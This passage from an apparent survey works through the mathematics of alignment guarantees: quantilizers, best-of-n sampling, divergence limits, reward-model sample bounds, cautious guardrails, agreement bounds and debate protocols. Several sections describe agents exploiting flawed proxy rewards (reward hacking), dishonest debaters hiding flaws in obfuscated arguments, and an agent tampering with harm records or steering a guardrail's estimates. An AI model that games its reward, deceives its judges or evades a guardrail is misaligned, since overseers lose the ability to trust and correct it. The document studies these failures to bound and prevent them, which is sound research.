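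Suppose the hidden part is +1 for 99% of the reference policy's actions and −99 for the other 1%, so it averages zero. If the proxy ranks the bad actions highest, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 loses 99 every time. Carey proves that when the hidden part can be as high as c, the guarantee falls by a further c(1 − q)/q, which is 99 here. If the hidden part has no upper limit, the quantilizer has no guarantee, though imitating the reference policy still has one.

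Carey also tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks with flawed proxies. Agents that maximized the proxy exploited it in all three: a car stayed on a hill instead of driving to the finish, a hopping robot leaned forward and fell over, and a pinball player trapped the ball between two bumpers. Quantilizers did better than these agents on every task. The strictest quantilizer, with q = 0.01, was also much better than simple imitation at hopping, but quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation at driving and pinball. Pinball was the only task in which the hidden part was never positive, so the guarantee did not predict where quantilizing would help most. The bound also covers only an exact quantilizer, while the tested quantilizers were neural networks trained to imitate the top demonstrations.

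### Best-of-n sampling

Best-of-n sampling is a common way to improve a language model's answers without retraining it. The reference model generates n responses, a reward model scores them, and the user gets the highest-scoring one.

The quantilizer's inequality also holds for best-of-n, with n in place of 1/q. Best-of-n can return a response only if it is among the n samples, and the chance of that is at most n times its chance of appearing in a single sample. With n = 100, a catastrophic response that has a one-in-a-million chance of appearing in a single sample is therefore returned with probability at most 1 in 10,000, the same bound as for a quantilizer at q = 0.01.

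Researchers usually measure the distance from the reference policy by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For a policy P and a reference policy Q, it is

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(y) · log(P(y)/Q(y)),

the average log ratio of the two probabilities over responses y drawn from P. Under best-of-n this ratio is never above n, so the KL divergence is at most log n.

We can get a tighter bound by ranking each response by the share u of the reference model's responses that score lower. If ties are negligible, the rank u of the best of n samples has density n · u^(n−1), so log u averages −1/n. The average of log(n · u^(n−1)) is therefore log n − (n − 1)/n, which is about 3.6 at n = 100 and 5.9 at n = 1,000.

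*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proves that this formula is only an upper bound on the KL divergence, though many papers had treated it as exact. If a model has two equally likely answers, the KL divergence can't exceed log 2, about 0.69, however large n is. The formula is accurate when the model is unlikely to give the same response twice in n samples.

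### Heavy-tailed errors

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers train a language model to maximize its proxy reward minus β times its KL divergence from the reference model. A larger β keeps the model closer to the reference.

A limit on KL divergence is much weaker than a limit on the probability ratio. KL divergence averages the logarithm of the ratio, so even a huge ratio can add little. Best-of-100 has a KL divergence of at most 3.6, but other policies with the same divergence can cause our one-in-a-million catastrophe about 31% of the time.

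Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that when a proxy's errors are heavy-tailed, some policies have an arbitrarily high proxy reward and an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the reference policy. Errors are heavy-tailed if the probability of an error above x eventually shrinks more slowly than any exponential. If the true reward is light-tailed, its average under these policies approaches a value no higher than the reference policy's.

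For example, suppose the proxy's error exceeds x with probability 1/x² for x above 1. Errors above a million then occur once in 10¹² responses. A policy that makes them occur once in 100,000 responses raises the average proxy reward by about 20, with a KL divergence of only 0.00015. Getting the same gain from errors above a billion requires a KL divergence of only 0.0000002. If errors exceed x with probability e^(−x) instead, the same gain requires a KL divergence of about 20, however large the errors the policy makes more frequent.

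Kwa and colleagues also prove that if the error is light-tailed and independent of the true reward, and the true reward has no upper limit, then under mild conditions the best policy's true reward grows without limit as β goes to zero.

Both results are limit arguments. The negative result proves that bad policies exist but not that training finds them, and Kwa and colleagues think training is more likely to increase both proxy reward and KL divergence. A real reward model also accepts only finitely many inputs, so its scores are bounded and can't be heavy-tailed in the strict sense. The practical outcome depends on how high its scores go and how likely the reference model is to produce the responses that get them.

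They measured this for two open reward models. The scores looked light-tailed in most tests, though one test on random text was ambiguous. They also searched for text that one of the models, Starling 7B, would overrate. A policy that returned the highest-scoring text they found 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of about 13.4, enough for best-of-n with n around 1.7 million, but it would raise the average reward by less than 0.03. These models were therefore not vulnerable to this attack, though light-tailed scores only suggest that the errors are light-tailed too.

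### Chi-squared and Rényi limits

Other measures of distance penalize large ratios more heavily. The chi-squared divergence, χ², is the average of (P/Q − 1)² over responses drawn from the reference policy. The Rényi divergence of order α is

D_α = log(average of (P/Q)^α) / (α − 1),

again averaged over the reference policy. It approaches the KL divergence as α goes to 1 and equals log(1 + χ²) at α = 2. As α goes to infinity, it approaches the logarithm of the largest ratio, which is what a quantilizer limits.

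The table gives each measure's value for best-of-100 when ties are negligible. It also gives the highest probability that a policy limited to that value can assign to a catastrophe with a one-in-a-million probability under the reference policy.

| What is limited | Value for best-of-100 | Highest possible probability of the catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| KL divergence | 3.6 | 31% |
| Chi-squared divergence | 49 | 0.7% |
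| Largest probability ratio | 100 | 0.01% |

*Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves that a limit on Rényi divergence of any order above 1 caps the rise in average reward, even for many heavy-tailed rewards. The theorem covers rewards whose probability of exceeding x shrinks at least as fast as exp(−x^θ), up to constants, for some positive θ, which excludes the 1/x² example.

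The two limits favour different policies. Under a KL limit, the best policy multiplies each response's probability by an exponential function of its reward. Under a chi-squared limit, it multiplies the probability by the amount by which the reward exceeds a threshold, and assigns zero probability to responses below it. A response 20 units above the threshold then gets twice the weight of one 10 units above, compared with about 22,000 times the weight under exponential weighting at a temperature of 1.

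The cap is loose at realistic sizes. Suppose the reward exceeds x with probability e^(−√x). Best-of-100 then raises the average reward from 2 to about 28.5, a gain of about 26.5, while the theorem's constants give a cap of at least 445 for a Rényi divergence of order 2. The cap applies to the reward being optimized, so if that is the proxy, the theorem limits how much the proxy's score can rise but doesn't guarantee that the true reward improves.

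In experiments with deliberately heavy-tailed rewards, Zhang and colleagues found that Rényi penalties reduced this inflation and kept the proxy closer to the true reward than a KL penalty did.

### Correlated proxies

A guarantee about the true reward needs some assumption about how the proxy relates to it. Cassidy Laidlaw and colleagues assumed in 2024 that the two have a correlation r under the reference policy. If we measure each gain over the reference policy in standard deviations, their bound is

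true gain ≥ (proxy gain − √((1 − r²) · χ²)) / r.

To derive the bound, we can split the proxy into r times the true reward plus a remainder that is uncorrelated with the true reward and has variance 1 − r². By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, a change of policy can shift a quantity's average by at most the square root of the product of its variance and χ². The remainder can therefore account for at most √((1 − r²) · χ²) of the proxy's gain, and the rest must come from the true reward.

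For an agent that acts over many steps, χ² has to compare how often the two policies visit each state and take each action there. Comparing only their choices within each state isn't enough, because a small change in behaviour can lead to very different states. For a single response to a prompt, the two comparisons are the same.

The table applies the bound to best-of-n with a normally distributed proxy and a correlation of 0.9. All gains are in standard deviations.

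| Samples n | Proxy gain | Guaranteed true gain | True gain if both rewards are jointly normal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.03 | 0.59 | 0.93 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.71 | 1.38 |
| 20 | 1.87 | 0.60 | 1.68 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 0.11 | 2.02 |
| 100 | 2.51 | −0.61 | 2.26 |

The guaranteed gain in true reward is highest at around ten samples, and at 100 samples the bound no longer rules out a loss. In the well-behaved case, the true reward keeps rising. A correlation of 0.9 between the proxy and the true reward is compatible with both outcomes, because it describes typical responses and best-of-100 selects unusual ones.

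### Stopping early

Training can also be stopped before the policy exploits the proxy's errors. In 2023 Jacek Karwowski and colleagues derived a rule for when to stop. They describe a policy by how often it takes each action in each state. The average reward is a linear function of these frequencies, so each reward function has a direction of steepest increase. The rule assumes that the true reward's direction is known to be within an angle θ of the proxy's.

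Training at first moves as directly as it can toward higher proxy reward, but it has to turn when a frequency reaches zero, because frequencies can't be negative. If the proxy's direction is within an angle θ of the true reward's, and the path is now at an angle φ to the proxy's direction, then the path is within θ + φ of the true reward's direction. As long as θ + φ is less than 90 degrees, every step increases the true reward. Once θ + φ exceeds 90 degrees, a step may reduce the true reward, so training should stop.

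With θ = 30°, training can continue until φ reaches 60°. If rewards are scaled so that a unit step in the direction of steepest increase adds 1, each unit of movement at φ = 40° adds at least 0.34 to the true reward. At φ = 70°, each unit still adds 0.34 to the proxy but may lower the true reward by as much as 0.17.

This guarantee has no unspecified constants, but someone has to supply θ. If θ might be as large as 80 degrees, training has to stop when the path has turned by only 10 degrees, which may give up most of the available improvement. The calculation also needs the frequencies for every state, which is feasible in a small simulated environment but not for a language model.

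### When more samples make things worse

In 2025 Audrey Huang and colleagues studied how much true reward best-of-n loses when the proxy is wrong. *Privacy Without Regret* (Jain, Bhattad and Chowdhury, 2026) restates the main results of that study. Let ε be the proxy's root-mean-square error on the reference model's responses. Regret is the true reward lost compared with some better policy, and the coverage C is that policy's average probability ratio to the reference model. For any selection method, there are rewards for which the regret is at least ε√C/4. The regret of best-of-n can be much larger, growing roughly as ε√n.

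To see where the √n comes from, suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1 and ε is 0.01. The proxy might overrate 1% of responses by 0.1 and score the rest correctly. Best-of-100 then has a 63% chance of drawing at least one overrated response. The proxy might instead overrate one response in 10,000 by 1, which gives the same ε. Best-of-10,000 also has a 63% chance of drawing at least one overrated response, and it may then lose all the available reward.

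The worst proxy is therefore different for each n, and ordinary errors can do far less damage. If all responses are equally good and the errors are normally distributed with the same ε, best-of-100 picks a response that the proxy overrates by 0.025 on average. With 10,000 samples, the average rises only to 0.039.

Huang and colleagues also proposed a variant based on the chi-squared divergence, whose regret stays within a constant factor of the minimum. Jain and colleagues add random noise to the scores before choosing, which also protects the privacy of the people whose preferences trained the reward model. For normal errors and the right amount of noise, they bound the regret by 3ε√C, which is 12 times the minimum, once n is large enough. With ε = 0.35, C = 2 and rewards up to 5, the bound requires several billion samples if we set the unspecified constants to 1. In their experiments, ordinary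 best-of-n got worse beyond some n, but the noisy version did not.

*Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (Sriraman and Block, 2026) reaches a more favourable conclusion by measuring the win rate instead of the average reward. The win rate is how often a response is truly better than a random response from the reference model, with ties counted as half. The paper proves that best-of-n with a well-chosen n has the best achievable win rate, up to a logarithmic factor.

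Part of the proof applies the factor-n inequality to disagreement between the proxy and the true reward. Suppose the two disagree on a share e of random pairs of responses. The true win rate of best-of-n is then at most n · e below its win rate according to the proxy, which is n/(n + 1) when ties are negligible. If e is 1%, the guaranteed win rate is highest at n = 9, where it is 90% minus 9%, or 81%. At n = 100 the bound is below zero and guarantees nothing. No n guarantees a win rate above 50% unless e is below about 8%, and the bound doesn't show how many human comparisons are needed to reach that accuracy.

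The win rate is a reasonable measure of ordinary quality but a poor measure of safety. A disastrous answer once in 1,000 responses lowers a policy's win rate by at most 0.1 percentage points, however bad the answer is. The ε√n regret comes from rare, severe errors that hardly affect the win rate, so the two analyses can both be right.

Sriraman and Block also propose a variant that remains safe as n grows. It draws n responses and returns a random one from the top 1/M, so it is in effect a quantilizer with q = 1/M. With M = 10 and 1,000 samples, for example, it chooses at random among the top 100. The disagreement can reduce the win rate by roughly M · e, however large n is. At M = 100, an exact quantilizer has a proxy win rate of 99.5%, compared with 99.0% for best-of-100, with the same cap on the probability ratio.

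### Bounds beside measured curves

Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2025), in *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens*, give bounds and measurements for soft best-of-n, which chooses randomly among the n samples but favours higher scores. They generated responses with a small language model, Olmo-2 1B, selected among them with a strong or a weak reward model, and used another language model to judge true quality. With the weak reward model, quality fell at large n, and softer selection reduced the fall.

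Their bounds are consistent with this but don't predict where the fall begins. When responses are selected by the true reward itself, one bound caps the improvement in that reward at √(KL/2) times the maximum reward. With the KL formula for best-of-n, this cap exceeds the maximum reward from n = 20 onward, so the bound is vacuous. Their regret bound for best-of-n has a term that doesn't grow with n but depends on how likely the reference model is to produce the top-scoring responses. If that probability is one in a million for both the proxy and the true reward, and the proxy is never off by more than 0.01, this term is 20, although the regret can't exceed 1.

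In *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026) prove exactly how much the best policy under a KL penalty of strength λ improves on the reference model, measured by the reward used in training. The gain is λ times the sum of the KL divergences between the two policies in both directions. The proof uses the fact that the best policy's log ratio to the reference model is the reward divided by λ, minus a constant. Averaging this log ratio under each policy and subtracting the two averages cancels the constant and leaves the formula. They also show how to estimate the gain before any training, using only the reference model's responses.

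They compared this limit with measurements on a safety task and a summarization task. Best-of-n came close to it on both, while PPO and GRPO, two widely used reinforcement learning algorithms, gained considerably less reward for the same KL divergence. Coming close to the limit helps only if the reward is right. Monteiro Paes and colleagues also prove that the possible gap between training on the proxy and training on the true reward grows with the proxy's error and with 1/λ.

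The best-known measurements of over-optimization come from Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton, who in 2022 used a large reward model in place of human judgement and trained smaller ones to imitate it. For best-of-n, they found that the true reward followed d(a − bd), where d is the square root of the KL divergence and a and b are fitted constants. If a were 0.6 and b were 0.15, the true reward would peak at d = 2, a KL divergence of 4, or about 150 samples. Like a scaling law, this curve is a fit, not a bound. They could locate the peak because they had the large reward model to check against, but a developer with only the proxy sees its score keep rising past the peak.

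## Alignment methods with bounds on data, questions or messages

A reward model learns from a finite number of human judgements, so its developer has to know how many are enough. People usually make these judgements by comparing two answers to the same prompt. In the standard Bradley–Terry model, the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B is 1/(1 + e^(−d)), where d is A's reward minus B's. If d is 0.4, people prefer A about 60% of the time.

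### How many comparisons a reward model needs

Suppose we choose between two answers by picking whichever wins more of n comparisons. If the better answer wins 60% of the time, we choose wrongly with probability at most e^(−0.02n), which is 1% at 230 comparisons. If it wins only 51% of the time, the same guarantee takes 23,000 comparisons, but a wrong choice matters less because the answers are almost equally good. For a given n, regret is largest when the difference between the answers is about 1/√n, which is too small to detect reliably, and the regret is then of the same order.

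Banghua Zhu, Michael Jordan and Jiantao Jiao proved a general bound of this kind in 2023. It applies when the reward is a weighted sum of k features and the learner marks down answers it has little data about. After n comparisons, the learner's regret is at most of order √(k/n), times a factor for how well the comparisons cover the best answers. With 100 features and all other factors set to 1, the bound is 0.1 after 10,000 comparisons and 0.01 after a million.

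The rate depends on how regret is defined. *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* (Kang, 2026) compares two other measures. The first is the loss in KL-penalized reward. It falls as 1/n because it is proportional to the KL divergence between the learned policy and the best one, which grows roughly as the square of the error in the learned reward. The second is the reward lost by always giving the answer that the learned reward ranks highest. Kang proves that this loss falls exponentially if the best answer's reward exceeds every other answer's by a fixed margin.

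| What is measured | Regret after n comparisons | Comparisons needed to cut it tenfold |
|---|---|---|
| Reward lost, with no margin assumed | 1/√n | 100 times as many |
| Loss in reward minus a KL penalty | 1/n | 10 times as many |
| Reward lost by the top-ranked answer, with a margin | e^(−cn) | A fixed number more |

Under Kang's conditions, any candidate reward that puts a wrong answer first also predicts people's choices worse, by at least some fixed amount γ in average log loss. The chance that n random comparisons hide a fixed gap shrinks exponentially. For comparisons between two answers, the expected regret is at most

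2ΔN · e^(−cn), where c = γ²/(128(log 2 + 2B)²).

B caps the size of the rewards, Δ is the largest possible loss from a wrong answer, and N is at most the number of candidate rewards. With B = 1, Δ = 2, a million candidates and γ = 0.01, reaching a regret of 0.01 takes about 184 million comparisons. Reducing the regret to 0.001 takes only 21 million more.

The margin condition is strict because it applies to every candidate reward, not just the true one. If the candidates vary continuously, as a neural network's outputs do with its weights, then moving gradually from a reward that ranks answer A first to one that ranks answer B first passes through a tie for first place. Such a class therefore meets the condition only if all its rewards agree on the best answers, which leaves nothing to learn about which answers are best. Kang acknowledges that the class in the paper's simulation includes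 a reward under which all answers tie. Even so, regret in that simulation, which had six possible answers, fell more like an exponential than like 1/n over the first 1,000 comparisons.

### When low error does not mean low regret

In 2024 Lukas Fluri and colleagues proved that a learned reward can have a low error on its data and still lead to high regret once a policy is optimized for it. For any data distribution that covers every possible choice, a sufficiently low error guarantees low regret. But this guarantee is pointwise rather than uniform, because no single error level is low enough for every such distribution.

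For example, suppose the reference model gives one harmful answer once in a million responses. The learned reward scores that answer 1 too high, enough to make it the highest-scoring answer, and scores everything else correctly. The average error over the reference model's responses is one in a million, yet a policy that maximizes the learned reward gives the harmful answer every time. Limiting how hard the system optimizes would reduce the damage.

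The two results differ because only Kang's assumes a positive lower bound on γ. Kang fixes the candidate rewards and the distribution of answers in advance, so every misleading reward is detectably worse by at least γ. Fluri and colleagues let the distribution vary, so the gap can be arbitrarily small. In the example, only about two comparisons in a million include the harmful answer, and γ is about 0.00000024. With the other numbers unchanged, Kang's bound then requires about 3 × 10¹⁷ comparisons. A sharper proof would reduce this number, but it would still take half a million comparisons on average for the harmful answer to appear once.

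### Copying a demonstrator and asking when unsure

A system can also copy a person instead of learning a reward. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) analyses an imitator that gradually takes over from a demonstrator in an environment that never restarts. Earlier theory assumed repeated episodes, with the environment reset after each one. Unlike the agents that ask a mentor for help avoiding traps while they pursue reward, this imitator only tries to act as the demonstrator would.

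The imitator assigns a weight to each policy that the demonstrator might be following, and updates the weights whenever the demonstrator acts. It considers only policies whose weight is at least a fraction α of the combined weight of that policy and all those ranked above it. It takes each action with the lowest probability that any of these policies gives it, and with the remaining probability it asks the demonstrator to act. Suppose the only actions are left and right, and two policies qualify, one that goes left 70% of the time and another that goes left 50% of the time. The imitator then goes left with probability 0.5, goes right with probability 0.3 and asks with probability 0.2.

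Let w be the initial weight of the demonstrator's true policy. With probability at least 1 − α/w, the imitator always keeps that policy among those it considers. While it does, it never chooses an action itself with a higher probability than the demonstrator would. If it asks the demonstrator to act with probability θ, this adds at most θ times the demonstrator's own probability of taking that action, so each action is at most 1 + θ times as likely as it would be with the demonstrator in charge. If θ stays at or below 1% for 1,000 steps, no course of events becomes more than 1.01^1,000, or about 21,000, times as likely. A disaster that had a one-in-a-million chance with the demonstrator in charge then has a probability of at most about 2%, plus the α/w chance that the imitator stops considering the true policy.

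Cohen and colleagues also limit how much the imitator asks. With A possible actions, the expected sum of θ³ over all time is at most

(A/α³) · (24/w + 12).

The imitator may ask infinitely many questions, but they must become rarer. Like the cap on the total error of Solomonoff's predictor, this bound doesn't determine when the questions come.

The cap is also far larger than the number of questions the imitator asked in one test. There, it stood in for a travel agent who chooses restaurants for three fussy clients, with 531,441 possible policies and α = 10⁻¹⁴. Over 32,768 steps, about 12,300 of which called for a recommendation, it asked about 487 questions on average, and no client quit in any of 20 runs. The theorem's cap for this case is about 2 × 10⁵⁰ questions, so the imitator could ask one at every step for that many steps without exceeding it.

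Their general bound on bad events, which doesn't require knowing θ, is weaker still. With w = 0.001, α = 0.00001, two actions and 1,000 steps, it is informative only for events whose probability under the demonstrator is below about 10^(−158,000,000). If an initial period of pure observation raised w to 0.5 and α in proportion, the cap on the sum of θ³ would shrink by a factor of about 50 billion.

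The guarantees assume realizability, meaning that the demonstrator's policy is on the list, and choosing α requires an estimate of w. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that realizability is infeasible in many settings.

### A cautious bound on harm

The same rule for choosing serious candidates can be used in a guardrail, a program that blocks an agent's action if the risk of harm is too high. Nobody knows the true risk, so *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) uses the highest risk that any plausible theory of the world predicts.

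One of their theorems covers independent observations from a single source. After some number of observations, the true risk never exceeds the risk predicted by the theory with the largest product of weight and predicted harm. The theorem gives no rate, so users can't tell from it when to start trusting the guardrail.

Another of their theorems holds at every step and doesn't need independent data. One divided by the true theory's weight never rises on average, so the chance that this weight ever falls below a fraction δ of its initial value is at most δ. For example, if the true theory starts with a weight of 0.001, its weight has at most a 5% chance of ever dropping below 0.00005. Setting α just under 0.00005 therefore gives the true theory at least a 95% chance of staying among the serious candidates forever. As long as it does, the true risk of every action is at most the highest risk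 that any serious candidate predicts.

This removes the waiting time but can make the guardrail block far too many actions. With α = 0.00005 and a leading theory of weight 0.5, almost 14,000 theories can qualify, and any one of them can block an action. Bengio and colleagues tested the method on a game with ten levers and 1,024 theories, where a reward above a threshold caused an explosion. With a very small α, the guardrail blocked almost everything, so the agent rarely died but earned little reward, while with α near 1 it blocked few actions and the agent often died. At intermediate values, it did about as well as a guardrail that averaged the theories' predictions.

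Risks also add up over repeated actions, so a 10% risk per action gives the agent a 93% chance of dying within 25 actions.

As long as the records are accurate, a theory that predicts harm and one that predicts recorded harm fit the data equally well. With a small enough α, both probably stay among the serious candidates. A guardrail that counts tampering with the records as harmful could therefore block the first attempt.

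The theorem assumes that the true theory has a positive initial weight and that the guardrail can calculate all the weights exactly. In practice a neural network would have to estimate them. An agent might then learn to propose actions whose risk the network underestimates. Bengio and colleagues list this problem and the excess caution among their open questions.

### The price of agreement

In 1976 Robert Aumann proved that if two ideal reasoners start with the same probabilities and then learn different things, their current estimates must be equal if those estimates are common knowledge. This means that each knows both estimates, knows that the other knows them, and so on. Later work showed that if the two take turns announcing their estimates, the estimates become common knowledge after finitely many messages, but it gave no upper bound on the number of messages.

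*The Complexity of Agreement*, by Aaronson, limits how many messages the reasoners need. For estimates between 0 and 1, they agree to within ε, with probability at least 1 − δ, after at most 1/(δε²) messages. If ε and δ are both 0.1, the limit is 1,000 messages, however much each of them knows.

The proof tracks the average square of the estimates over all the situations the reasoners consider possible. Suppose an estimate of 0.5 becomes 0.4 or 0.6 with equal probability after a message. The average stays at 0.5, but the average square rises from 0.25 to 0.26. As long as the reasoners disagree by more than ε with probability at least δ, each message raises the average square by more than δε². The average square can't exceed 1, so this level of disagreement has to end.

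This agreement may be temporary, like a metastable stretch. Aaronson notes that in perverse cases two reasoners nearly agree for many steps and then disagree violently. The bounds are also larger when the reasoners are less than ideal. If they can send only "high", "medium" or "low", the bound rises from 1,000 messages to about 3 million because of a constant in the proof, which Aaronson didn't try to reduce. If they have limited computing power, his method takes time exponential in 1/(δ³ε⁶), and that exponent is on the order of a billion in this example.

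Agreement doesn't imply accuracy, since two people who ignore their evidence and both say 1/2 agree at once. *Agreement Implies Accuracy for Substitutable Signals* (2021) shows that it does when, roughly, each person's information is worth less to someone who already has the other's. The amount of communication needed also depends on what people discuss. *Computationally Efficient Collaborative Communication Via Regularity-Based Coarsening* (2026) shows that reasoners who exchange opinions about the best action may need arbitrarily many bits, even in games that a better protocol could solve with few.

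Nayebi (2026), in *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment*, extends Aaronson's result to N people and AI systems that must agree on M objectives, such as honesty and privacy, without starting from the same probabilities. If each objective depends on which of D states the world is in, agreement takes at most on the order of

MN²D + M³N⁷/(ε²δ²)

messages. Nayebi also proves that in the worst case every protocol needs at least on the order of MN² log(1/ε) bits. With ten objectives, five participants, 1,000 states, ε = δ = 0.1 and all constants set to 1, the upper bound is about 780 billion messages and the lower bound is about 580 bits.

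Nayebi proves a lower bound of order MN²(Dν + log(1/ε)) for protocols in which each bit can shift beliefs only by a limited factor, under some further conditions. Here ν measures how far apart the initial beliefs are, and at ν = 0.1 the bound is about 26,000 bits. Nayebi describes the upper and lower bounds for these protocols as matching except for an added term, but in this example that term is almost the entire upper bound. The match is more meaningful when D is huge. If 100 yes-or-no features describe the state, D is about 10³⁰, and both bounds are of order 10³¹ or more.

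Nayebi concludes that encoding "all human values" is inherently intractable. The general lower bound grows in proportion to M, the number of separate objectives, so it supports this conclusion only if M is enormous. It is also a worst-case bound, and real objectives may overlap enough to need less communication.

For agents with limited computation, the paper gives an upper bound of about 10^(10^13) elementary operations, even for two agents with one objective and very loose tolerances. The bound is for one protocol, so it doesn't show that agreement requires that many operations.

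A lower bound on sampling is more relevant in practice. Agents that learn about each other's beliefs by sampling can need about 1/ν samples to detect a disagreement of size ν, so a disagreement about a one-in-a-billion event can take about a billion samples. The bound supports Nayebi's advice to test the most dangerous situations directly instead of sampling all situations evenly. It doesn't establish the paper's claim that reward hacking is "globally inevitable", because a system also has to find and exploit the cases that the samples missed.

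### Debates that limit the judge's work

In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed training two AI systems to argue opposite sides of a question before a human judge. Their theorem assumed debaters with unlimited computation. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023), Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras limit the honest debater to a realistic amount of computation.

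Two debaters argue over a question that a computation of T steps could settle, where some steps need human judgement, such as whether a scientific study has a clear flaw. One debater writes out every step. The other points to a step it considers wrong, and the judge checks only that step. If the final answer is wrong, at least one step must be wrong, and an honest opponent can find it by redoing the computation. The honest debater's work grows as T log T, while the number of questions for the judge doesn't grow with T.

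People often disagree, so another version of the protocol treats each judgement as random. The first debater states the probability that a person would say yes, and the judge polls people to check a disputed figure. Small errors at many steps can add up, so the poll must be more precise if the conclusion is sensitive to them. A constant K measures this sensitivity. If the probability of each judgement changes by at most ε, the probability of the final answer changes by at most Kε. K is 1 for a plan that rests on a single judgement, and close to 100 for a plan that needs 100 yes judgements, each nearly certain.

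The number of judgements in a poll grows as K² and again doesn't depend on T. In the published protocol it is 192 · (150K)² · log 100, which is about 20 million for K = 1 and 200 billion for K = 100. The honest side then wins at least 60% of the time, and repeated debates can raise that figure. At K = 1, the protocol saves human effort only if checking every step would take more than about 20 million judgements. The proof has a computer-checked version with different constants, and a tighter analysis might show that far fewer judgements are enough.

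The debaters also have to write out an argument so complete that a person with enough time could check all of it. They can avoid this by breaking a claim into subclaims and arguing about only one at a time. However, a dishonest debater can split an easy question into 1,000 subclaims, one of them false and none of them easy to check. The opponent may know that there is a flaw but have only a one-in-1,000 chance of guessing where it is. Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem, and it also came up in debate experiments.

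In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) describe a debate between a prover, who splits a claim into subclaims, and an estimator, who assigns each subclaim a probability. The prover must then pick one probability and argue that it is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that subclaim. If neither side can locate the flaw, the estimator wins. An honest estimator can win on average against a dishonest prover without using much more computation than the prover.

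An honest prover is sure of winning only with a stable argument, one whose conclusion holds under small changes in the probabilities of its subclaims. Suppose a claim requires 1,000 independent subclaims all to be true. If each subclaim has a probability of 99.99%, the claim has a probability of 90%, but if each has a probability of 99.9%, the claim's probability falls to 37%. The estimator can defeat such an argument by slightly lowering each probability, even if the claim is true. A program with many overlapping tests is easier to defend because the conclusion doesn't depend on any single test. The protocol therefore rejects some true claims to avoid accepting false ones.

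The main theorem of an earlier preprint was wrong because of how the preprint defined stability. Three of its authors found the error, and the July 2026 revision corrects it by limiting changes in each subclaim's overall probability instead of its probability given other subclaims. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) develops protocols for computations that involve human judgement. These protocols need only one AI system to argue its case.

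The guarantee for prover-estimator debate covers almost all questions from a given distribution, so it can fail on rare ones. It also assumes that both sides play close to optimally, which self-play did not achieve for KataGo.
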